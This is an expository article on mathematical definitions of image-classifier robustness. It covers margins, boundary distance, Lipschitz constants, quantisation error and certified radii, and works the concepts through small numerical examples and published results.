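# Definitions of classifier robustness under input and parameter perturbations: margin, smoothness and Lipschitz-style criteria

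## Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is robust if small changes don't alter that assignment. The input may change, as when a camera sensor adds noise or an attacker alters some pixels. The classifier's parameters, the numbers learned in training, may also change, as when an engineer rounds them so that a program fits on a phone. The many formal definitions of robustness differ in which changes they consider and what must be preserved, but they share a few mathematical ideas.

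### Scores and decisions

A typical classifier computes one number for each class and then picks the class with the highest number. The first step is the score function F. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, to a list of C scores, one per class:

F(x) = (F₁(x), …, F_C(x))

f(x) = the class i for which F_i(x) is largest

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) calls the output of F a "soft decision". The term fits because the scores show how all the classes compare, while the decision f(x) keeps only the class with the highest score.

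In a neural network, F is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The raw scores from the last layer are called logits. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the decision, but it changes the distances between the scores.

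A classifier with two input numbers and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Let

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and give class A the score s/2 and class B the score −s/2. (Halving s makes the difference between the two scores equal to s itself.) Class A wins wherever s is positive and class B wherever s is negative. At the point (2, 1), s = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the scores are 2.5 and −2.5 and the decision is A. The points where s = 0 form a straight line, the decision boundary. With more inputs and more classes the boundary is a complicated surface, but it still consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

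### The size of a change

Write δ for a change to the input, so that x becomes x + δ. To call δ small, one needs a norm, a rule that gives every change a single size. Two norms dominate the literature:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

The change (−0.3, 0.4) has L2 size 0.5 and L-infinity size 0.4. The choice of norm hardly matters with two inputs, but it matters a great deal with many. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives a change of L2 size 1 and L-infinity size 0.01. Turning one black pixel white also gives a change of L2 size 1, but its L-infinity size is 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) observes that most work on adversarial examples uses one of these two norms.

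Two perturbations of equal size can have very different effects, so size alone does not fully describe a perturbation. A random perturbation comes from a process that does not depend on the classifier, such as sensor noise. A person or search program chooses an adversarial perturbation because it changes the classifier's decision. In the usual setting, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls evasion, the trained classifier stays fixed while the adversary searches the neighbourhood of a given input.

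Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference between adversarial and random perturbations. Suppose a score is the sum of all 10,000 pixel values. Lowering each pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 100. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 1 (0.01 times the square root of 10,000). Both changes have the same size in both norms. If a drop of 20 flips the decision, an adversary can cause it by lowering each pixel by 0.002. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel, five times as large, would have to lower the score by 20 times the typical amount.

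The same imbalance appears in real networks, although they are not plain sums. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe adversarial perturbations as easy to compute but rare in random noise, unless the noise is large. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that if adversarial changes made up more than a tiny part of all small changes, a few samples of random noise would find one. So a classifier that withstands noise in a thousand trials may still fail against a search for an adversarial change. The search is usually called an "attack", but the adversarial case is just the worst case, and, as Brau and colleagues point out, the mathematics does not require anyone to have bad intentions.

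### Two quantities called margin

The word "margin" has two meanings in this field, and they come in different units.

The score gap at x is the highest score minus the second highest. In the example, it is 2.5 − (−2.5) = 5. Computing it requires running the classifier only once.

The other is a distance between inputs, called the boundary distance. At x, it is the size of the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x), so it depends on the norm used to measure δ. Computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable in general. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) covers both quantities, calling them the logit margin and the input margin.

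The score gap can change without changing a point's distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying both scores in the example by 10 raises the gap at (2, 1) from 5 to 50, but the line s = 0 doesn't move, so the point's distance from it stays the same. Softmax shrinks the gap, turning the scores 2.5 and −2.5 into about 0.993 and 0.007, a gap of 0.987, also without changing any decision. Score gaps from different models are therefore not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the raw gaps of a large network can be ten times those of a lightweight one, according to *Caliber* (2026). For this reason, *Caliber* measures noise against each model's own median gap.

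Within a single model, the score gap can still indicate which inputs lie closer to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether it ranks inputs in the same order as their boundary distance. They took networks already trained to resist attacks and, for each one, estimated the boundary distance of 10,000 test images with a program that searches for the nearest input on the other side of the boundary. The two rankings agreed well for most of the networks, with correlations of up to 0.86 (1 is a perfect match), but much less well for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. The definitions do not guarantee this agreement, so one has to check it for each network. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, in which nearly every input lies so close to the boundary that an attack succeeds.

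Some papers, including *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), measure the output-side margin from the score of the correct class instead of the winning one. This margin equals the score gap only where the classifier is right. If the correct class at (2, 1) were B, for example, the margin would be −5, while the score gap would still be 5.

### The Lipschitz constant

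To connect changes in the input with changes in the scores, one needs to know how steep the score function can be. A function F satisfies the Lipschitz condition if some number L makes

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

true for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. If it is 3, an input change of size 0.1 can never move the scores by more than 0.3.

For a smooth function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is the largest length of the gradient (the vector of slopes in each input direction) over all inputs. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had given the constant as 1, which satisfies the Lipschitz inequality but is four times larger than necessary.

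A Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used for inputs and outputs, so it is incomplete unless both are given. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has constant √2 under the L2 norm on inputs and 2 under the L-infinity norm.

Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers, a core component of language models. After ordinary training, however, the constant's value is unknown, and estimates that are easy to compute tend to be far too high.

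The Lipschitz condition can hold for the scores but not for the decision. In the example, the points (1, 0.501) and (1, 0.499) lie 0.002 apart on either side of the line. At the first, s = 0.004 and the decision is A; at the second, s = −0.004 and the decision is B. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, the decision changes by 1 over that distance, a ratio of 500. If the points are ten times closer, the ratio is 5,000, and it grows without limit as they approach each other, so no L can satisfy the inequality. The score changes by 0.008 over the original distance, a ratio of 4, and this ratio stays the same however close the points are. Any classifier that uses more than one class has a jump like this in its decision somewhere, provided the input space is connected. The term "Lipschitz classifier" therefore refers to a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz.

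### Rounding to a grid

Quantisation replaces a number by the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, because small integers take less memory to store and less computation to multiply than long decimals. For a grid with step h, it divides a value v by h, rounds the result to an integer, moves that integer to the nearest end of the available range if it falls outside, and multiplies by h again. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two resulting errors. Rounding error is at most h/2, while clipping error, which affects values beyond the ends of the grid, has no such limit.

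A smaller step generally reduces rounding error but covers a narrower range, so more values may be clipped. Four bits can represent the integers −8 to 7, so a step of 0.1 gives a grid from −0.8 to 0.7. The value 0.47 rounds to 0.5, an error of 0.03, but 0.83 is outside the grid and is clipped to 0.7, an error of 0.13. A step of 0.2 extends the top of the grid to 1.4, so 0.83 rounds to 0.8, an error of only 0.03, but 0.47 rounds to 0.4, which increases its error to 0.07.

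*Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) avoids clipping by choosing the step so that the grid just reaches the largest absolute weight. With b bits, the step is that weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, so if the largest absolute weight is 1, the maximum error is about 0.004 with eight bits and 0.07 with four. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) states the same limit as a bound on the L-infinity size of the change to a layer's weights.

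Rounding an input with step h is an input perturbation with an L-infinity size of at most h/2, if nothing clips. Rounding a weight instead changes the function F for all inputs at once. An error of 0.03 in a weight shifts the layer's sum by 0.03 times the number that weight multiplies, which moves the decision boundary. Engineers often also round the intermediate values that pass between layers. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) distinguish robustness to input changes from quantisation error, which is the difference between the outputs of the original and rounded networks over a region of inputs. A network can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, rounding may barely affect a classifier even though a faint adversarial change to the input overturns its decisions.

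### What a definition has to fix

A definition of robustness must specify which of the input, the weights and the intermediate values may change, whether the change is random or worst-case, and where the condition applies. The Lipschitz inequality covers all pairs of inputs, including images that don't resemble anything real. α-robustness, proposed by Lassance and colleagues, limits the slope only within a given radius of a chosen set of points.

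A robustness definition must also specify the size of the perturbations it covers. For input changes, this usually requires both a norm and a radius, because the same radius can allow different changes under different norms. On a 10,000-pixel image, for example, an L-infinity radius of 0.01 allows changes of L2 size up to 1. For quantisation, the natural measure is the step size or the number of bits. Neither approach suits blur and fog well, so a corruption benchmark, which is a test set altered by a fixed list of distortions, grades them by severity.

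The choice of what must stay the same causes the most confusion. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) lists three versions, each of which measures robustness by the smallest change that produces a failure. In the prediction-change version, any new decision is a failure, whether right or wrong. In the corrupted-instance version, a failure is a decision on the changed input that differs from the correct class of the original input. The error-region version instead compares that decision with the correct class of the changed input. The three versions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the correct class, but they differ when the classifier is wrong on the original input. If the correct class at (2, 1) is B, the example classifier can still be robust there in the prediction-change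 sense, since it may output A throughout a neighbourhood. Under the other two versions, it has already failed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that a change of zero then counts as adversarial under an error-region definition.

A robustness criterion can also be stricter than requiring an unchanged decision, by limiting how far the scores move, or weaker, by requiring only that accuracy over a whole test set be preserved. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual decisions change. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026), rounding the weights of a CIFAR-10 network to six bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed the network's answer on 5.3% of the held-out images.

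## Robustness as distance to the decision boundary

Boundary distance describes a single input. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average it over the data to get one number for a whole classifier. For a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a function s, their definitions are:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ for which x + δ lies on or across the boundary s = 0

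ρ = the average of Δ(x) over the data

The point x + δ can be anywhere in the input space and need not resemble real data. A perturbation δ that puts this point exactly on the boundary counts as changing the decision.

### The distance for linear classifiers

If s(x) = w·x + b, changing x by δ changes s by w·δ. Among all changes of a given L2 size, those pointing along or against w change s the most, by ‖w‖₂ times that size. The L2 distance from x to the boundary is therefore |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

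In the example s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5. At (2, 1), s = 5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 5/5 = 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the point to (1.4, 0.2).

Under the L-infinity norm, both coordinates can move by the full amount at once. Lowering each by t lowers s by 7t, so the distance to the boundary is 5/7, or about 0.71. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinates' absolute values. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the general rule that the Lp distance to the boundary is |s(x)| divided by the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

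With several classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L2 distance to each boundary as the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1 and C's by 2, and the difference between A's weight vector and B's has length 1, while the difference between A's and C's has length 4. The boundary with B is then at distance 1 and the boundary with C at distance 0.5, even though C has the lowest score.

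### Large distances without correct answers

Δ and ρ measure robustness in the prediction-change sense, so they ignore the correct classes, and a classifier that is often wrong can still score well. A classifier that gives every input the same class has no boundary, so no change to the input can alter its decision. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat accuracy as a separate property. They contrast their measure with an earlier one by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong.

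A classifier can also be perfectly accurate and have a tiny ρ. Fawzi and colleagues construct a task with images of a single vertical or horizontal line, in which every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. With 2×2 images and a brightness shift of 0.05, a linear classifier that adds up the pixels and a quadratic classifier that uses the line's orientation both make no mistakes, but the average distance to the decision boundary is only 0.1 for the linear classifier and about 0.71 for the quadratic one.

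No other linear classifier would do better on this task. When a linear classifier makes no errors, the distance at x is s(x)/‖w‖₂ for one class and −s(x)/‖w‖₂ for the other. If the classes are equally common, averaging these distances over the data cancels b and leaves half the difference between the class means, measured along w. So ρ is at most half the distance between the class means. For classifiers that make errors, the bound has an extra term that grows with the error rate.

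The class means of real image collections are often close together, because images within a class vary so much. Fawzi and colleagues trained several support vector machines (SVMs) to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. Training an SVM involves finding a boundary with a wide gap between it and the nearest training points. They scaled every image to length 1. On average, a training image was 0.72 from the nearest image of the other class. The linear SVM had a test error of 7% and an average boundary distance of 0.08. The most flexible SVM had an error of 0.5% and a distance of 0.32, so accuracy and robustness improved together on this task. On photographs of airplanes and cars, however, all five SVMs had average distances between 0.03 and 0.06, even though the nearest image of the other class was on average 0.39 away.

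### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers search for a small change that alters the decision. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the score function as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from there until the decision changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to ensure it crosses the boundary. On the networks they tested, the search usually took fewer than three steps.

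A search that finds a decision-changing perturbation gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the smallest such perturbation can be no larger. The search can easily overshoot. For example, a classifier with one input might decide by the sign of s(x) = 4 − x². At x = 1 the score is 3 and the slope is −2, so DeepFool moves by 1.5, to x = 2.5. The decision has changed, so the search stops, but the boundary is at x = 2, only 1 away from the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it usually comes close.

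The DeepFool paper compares its attack with two others, dividing the size of each perturbation by the size of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023 with DeepFool and 0.024 with a much slower optimisation method. It was 0.12 with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, set just large enough to change the predicted class of 90% of the images. For GoogLeNet, a large network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the average was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with the single-step method. Relying on the single-step method would therefore overestimate GoogLeNet's robustness by a factor of about 25.

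A weak attack can also distort comparisons over time. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network further on single-step adversarial images, the single-step method exaggerated the gain in robustness and failed to show a loss that DeepFool detected after the first round. DeepFool can mislead too, because it follows gradients, and training that makes them less informative could raise its estimate without moving the boundary. The correlations that Ngnawé and colleagues found between score gaps and boundary distances also use distances found by a search, which are upper bounds on the true distances.

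A lower bound requires a proof that covers every smaller change, such as one based on the score gap and a Lipschitz constant.

### Minimum and average margin

ρ is an average, whereas the margin of an SVM is traditionally the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The two can move in opposite directions during training. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. A linear boundary can separate these training images perfectly, and the distances have an exact formula, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of an attack.

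The minimum distance to the boundary rose throughout training, towards the largest value a linear classifier can reach. The average distance fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. Most images ended up closer to the boundary, and the smallest adversarial changes became harder to see. Wu and Yu report similar behaviour in deep networks, where they had to approximate the distances. They point out that the minimum and average margins need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset.

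Wu and Yu argue that the average distance is more informative about robustness than the minimum. They are probably right, since one badly placed image can bring the minimum close to zero. But the average can hide how many inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose one classifier has ten inputs at distance 1, and another has five at 0.1 and five at 1.9, so both average 1. An adversary limited to changes of size 0.5 can't alter any of the first classifier's decisions but can alter half of the second's. For a fixed attack size, robustness depends on the share of inputs whose distance exceeds it. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) counts only the correctly classified inputs among them.

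### Random noise and the square root of the dimension

The gap between random and chosen changes in the sum of 10,000 pixels also appears in every linear classifier, because most of a random change runs parallel to the boundary. Let δ have length η and a random direction in d dimensions. Only the component of δ along w affects the decision. The squares of the d components add up to η², and no direction is favoured, so each component is typically about η/√d. The component along w must reach Δ(x) to cross the boundary, so η must be of order √d · Δ(x).

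The exact factor depends on how often one tolerates a flip. In high dimensions the component along w is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation η/√d, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in the harmful direction 1% of the time. The noise size at which 1% of random changes alter the decision is therefore about

η = √d · Δ(x) / 2.33

Fawzi and colleagues prove a version that doesn't use the normal approximation. At a flip rate of 1%, they bound the noise size between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary.

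Their linear SVMs fit the approximation well. The digit images have 784 pixels (28×28), so the formula predicts a ratio of 12 between the two distances. The measured values were 0.97 for random noise and 0.08 for chosen perturbations, a ratio of about 12. The colour photographs have 3,072 numbers each, so the predicted ratio is 24. The measured values were 0.94 and 0.04, which is close to the prediction, though 0.04 is too heavily rounded for a precise check.

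With only two dimensions, there is almost no protection against random changes. At (2, 1) in the running example, the boundary is at distance 1, and random changes of length 1.0005 already cross it 1% of the time.

The factor also depends on the noise distribution. Franceschi and colleagues studied noise drawn uniformly from all changes up to a given L-infinity size. Apart from constants that depend on the flip rate, the factor for a linear classifier is then ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. It equals √d if all the weights have the same size, and is about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction. If the classifier uses a single pixel, the factor is 1, because only that pixel's noise has any effect and nothing cancels it. The square-root rule for this kind of noise therefore depends on the classifier spreading its weight over many inputs.

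### Curvature of the boundary

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the result can be very different when the boundary is curved. If x is at the centre of a ball of its own class, the boundary is equally far in every direction, so random noise is as harmful as an adversarial perturbation of the same size. If the other class instead occupies a small ball near x, almost every random direction misses it, and noise of any size may be harmless. Fawzi and colleagues left some of their flexible SVMs out of the random-noise measurements because, as in the second case, those models gave one class only small pockets of the input space.

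For the √d factor to hold, the boundary must be flatter in higher dimensions. Noise that crosses a flat boundary at distance Δ has moved sideways by about √d · Δ. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R), which here is dΔ²/(2R). This departure is small compared with Δ only if R is much larger than dΔ/2.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a theorem based on this idea. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they fit the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the smallest radius of these balls. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

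Their theorem covers perturbations between the random and the adversarial. m directions are picked at random, and an adversary then finds the smallest combination of them that changes the label. With m = 1 this is random noise along a line, and with m = d, the input dimension, it is the ordinary adversarial case. For linear classifiers, the smallest such perturbation is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. An adversary limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times that distance.

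The same factor holds approximately for curved boundaries if κ times the boundary distance is at most about 0.2m/d. At m = d/100, this requires a radius of curvature at least about 500 times the boundary distance. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the current class and each nearby competing class, so the sharp corners where several classes meet don't violate it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction by estimating both distances on 1,000 images for each of four networks, using a search similar to DeepFool. With m = d/100, the measured factor averaged between 10.4 and 11.0, compared with a prediction of 10. The factor varied more between images for the small networks, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 for the one trained on handwritten digits and below 1 for the two ImageNet networks. These results are good evidence for the √(d/m) rule but only indirect evidence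 about curvature. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat away from the corners, but didn't estimate κ, which is hard in high dimensions.

Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition that doesn't require a smooth boundary. Near the boundary point closest to x, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes. Each plane's distance from that point is γ times the distance from x to the boundary. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold with an extra factor of 1 − γ in the lower bound and 1 + γ in the upper bound. Their predictions matched tests on VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, for a range of norms. The predictions were less accurate for noise added only to nearly white pixels, where some images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggest this may be because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise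 is related to the direction of the boundary, contrary to the assumption behind the predictions.

### Boundary thickness

A "smooth boundary" can mean one with low curvature or one across which the scores change gradually. These properties are independent. In the running example, multiplying both scores by 10 leaves the boundary straight but makes the scores change ten times as fast across it. Work on Laplacian networks uses smoothness in a third sense, for labels on a graph of data points.

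Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradual the change is. They take an input x that the classifier assigns to class i and a point x′ that it assigns to class j, and follow the straight line between them. Let g be the softmax score of i minus that of j. For two chosen levels a < b, the boundary thickness is

Θ = the average over pairs of ‖x − x′‖₂ × (the fraction of the line on which a < g < b)

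In the experiments, x is a training image and x′ is an adversarial example made from it. If a = 0, b = 1 and x′ is instead the boundary point nearest to x, the whole line segment from x to x′ counts, so the thickness at x equals its distance to the boundary.

In the running example, softmax gives g = 2/(1 + e⁻ˢ) − 1, which is 0 at the boundary and reaches 0.75 at s = ln 7, or about 1.95. Since s changes by 5 per unit of distance along w, the thickness between these levels is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Multiplying the scores by 10 reduces the thickness to 0.039 without changing any decision, so thickness alone can't guarantee robustness.

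Yang and colleagues' main experiment tested whether networks with thicker boundaries are nevertheless more robust in practice. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with the standard amount, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They measured thickness between the levels 0 and 0.75 on 320 images. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on images corrupted in 15 ways, such as by noise or blur, followed the same order.

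They then trained networks on adversarial images while varying one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the strength of weight decay. Networks with thicker boundaries generally had higher accuracy under attack and a smaller drop from training to test images. Distance to the boundary didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones, because the minimum distance was close to zero for all of them and the average, estimated along the direction of an attack, did not track robustness. This is in tension with Wu and Yu's case for the average margin, although they follow a model through training rather than comparing finished models.

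These correlations are across training methods that change many things besides thickness. Yang and colleagues also tried to thicken the boundary directly, by adding images of pure noise to mixup as an extra class. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6%, and accuracy under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels from 2.0% to 11.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by 6.1. The boundaries did become thicker, but training on noise may help for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that thickness caused the gains.

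## Robustness as score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant

Dividing the score gap by the Lipschitz constant, with a small correction for the norm, gives a certified radius within which the decision provably can't change. The gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores, and the constant limits how fast that gap can shrink as the input changes. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and an attack can't provide such a bound.

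### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the score function F has Lipschitz constant L, with the L2 norm on both inputs and scores, and class i wins at x with a score gap of m. Then

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L)

To prove this, let u = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖u‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. Class i's lead over another class j changes by u_i − u_j. For a given ‖u‖₂, the lead shrinks most when score i falls, score j rises by the same amount and the other scores don't change. Scores i and j then each change by ‖u‖₂/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2‖u‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The lead was at least m at x, so it remains positive if √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ < m. This holds for every j ≠ i, so the classifier still predicts class i.

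If we measure both inputs and scores in the Lp norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent formula. Under the L-infinity norm the factor is 2, because both scores can change at once by the full amount the Lipschitz constant allows.

In the running example, s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the scores are s/2 and −s/2. A step of length t along (3, 4) changes s by 5t and each score by 2.5t, so the score vector moves by 2.5√2 · t and L = 5/√2, about 3.54. At (2, 1) the gap is 5, and the certified radius is 5/(√2 · 5/√2) = 1, which equals the distance to the boundary. In the L-infinity norm, L is 3.5 and the certified radius is 5/(2 · 3.5) = 5/7, which also equals the distance to the boundary in that norm.

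### When the bound is tight

The bound is exact in this example because the two scores move by equal and opposite amounts and the gap between them shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

Without the first property, the bound can fall short even for a linear classifier. Give class A the score s and class B the score 0. The decisions and the gap are the same as before, but now L = 5 and the certified radius at (2, 1) is 5/(√2 · 5), or about 0.71. Bounding the lead directly avoids this loss. Let K_ij be the Lipschitz constant of F_i − F_j. The decision then can't change within

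the smallest value, over all j ≠ i, of (F_i(x) − F_j(x)) / K_ij

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this tighter form. Here K_AB = 5 however the scores are split, so the radius is 1. For linear classifiers with any number of classes, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

The second property fails when the scores are steep in some places and flat in others, as they can be after softmax. Luo and colleagues show that softmax's exact Lipschitz constant is 1/2, although earlier literature had given 1. In the running example, softmax halves the constant to about 1.77, but it shrinks the gap at (2, 1) from 5 to 0.987. The certified radius drops from 1 to about 0.39 even though the boundary hasn't moved, so it is better to compute certificates from the logits.

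### Gap and slope together

Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the gap and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Neither a large gap nor a small L is therefore evidence of robustness on its own. For example, a network with L = 1 and a gap of 0.001 has a certified radius of only 0.0007.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, where the network with the far smaller score gap is more robust. A standard 56-layer network has a gap of 10.2 but loses all of it within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

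A stable decision can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Accuracy under the worst attack of size ε is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack of that size.

### Local constants

The global constant depends on the steepest place in the whole input space, which may be nowhere near x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal guarantees on the robustness of a classifier against adversarial manipulation*, use only the slope near x. Let K_ij(x, R) be the Lipschitz constant of F_i − F_j within distance R of x. For any choice of R, the decision can't change within

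the smaller of R and the smallest value, over all j ≠ i, of (F_i(x) − F_j(x)) / K_ij(x, R)

The cap at R is needed because the slope may be greater outside the ball. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise the Lipschitz constant, so one chooses the R that gives the largest radius.

The one-input classifier with s(x) = 4 − x², on which DeepFool overshot, shows the benefit of a local Lipschitz constant. Its slope grows in magnitude without limit as x grows, so it has no finite global constant and the global certificate fails everywhere. Within R of x = 1, the slope's magnitude is at most 2(1 + R), and s(1) = 3. The certified radius is largest when R = 3/(2(1 + R)), which gives about 0.82. The true distance to the decision boundary is 1, and DeepFool gave an upper bound of 1.5.

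In neural networks, the global constant can be far larger than the local ones. Leino and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and obtained an upper bound on the order of 10⁷ on its global constant. A search around the test images found local constants averaging about 96, but a search can miss the steepest place, so this figure is only a lower estimate and can't support a certificate. Using valid local bounds also takes more computation, because each input needs its own bound, whereas a global bound is computed only once.

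### Multiplying the layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If the first layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. In the L2 norm, the constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix W is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. In the L-infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

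The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together, the layers return each coordinate to its original size, so the true constant is 1.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that, for the L2 norm, the product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLU, with the direction the next layer stretches most, and they argue that this rarely happens in practice. Each mismatch can introduce another factor of error, so the bound may get much looser with depth. The product can also grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with spectral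 norm 2 give a bound of about a million.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty arises because each ReLU unit can be on or off. For a fixed set of active units, the network is linear and its steepness is easy to compute. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ such sets (about 10³⁰ for 100 units), and the constant is the largest steepness among those that occur. Scaman and Virmaux instead propose a tighter upper bound that treats the layers in consecutive pairs.

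### Building layers with a known constant

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard to find, so one can build a network whose constant is known in advance. If every layer has constant 1, the product bound is 1 at any depth.

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) uses a training penalty to push each layer's Lipschitz constant towards 1. The penalty is smallest when the layer's weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector, or has the nearest equivalent property if it isn't square. Adding the outputs of two branches, each with constant 1, can give a constant of 2, so Parseval networks take a weighted average instead.

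The effect of the penalty is easiest to follow through a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. Brau and colleagues show that with a suitable step size, each update on the penalty alone replaces a singular value σ by

σ · (1 + (1 − σ²)/2)

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, so the value approaches 1 quickly. During real training, though, each update to reduce classification error moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few corrective steps. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is not exact for a Parseval network. Cisse and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images matched the best networks of the time and that accuracy on adversarial images improved, though the improvement depends on the attacks they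 used.
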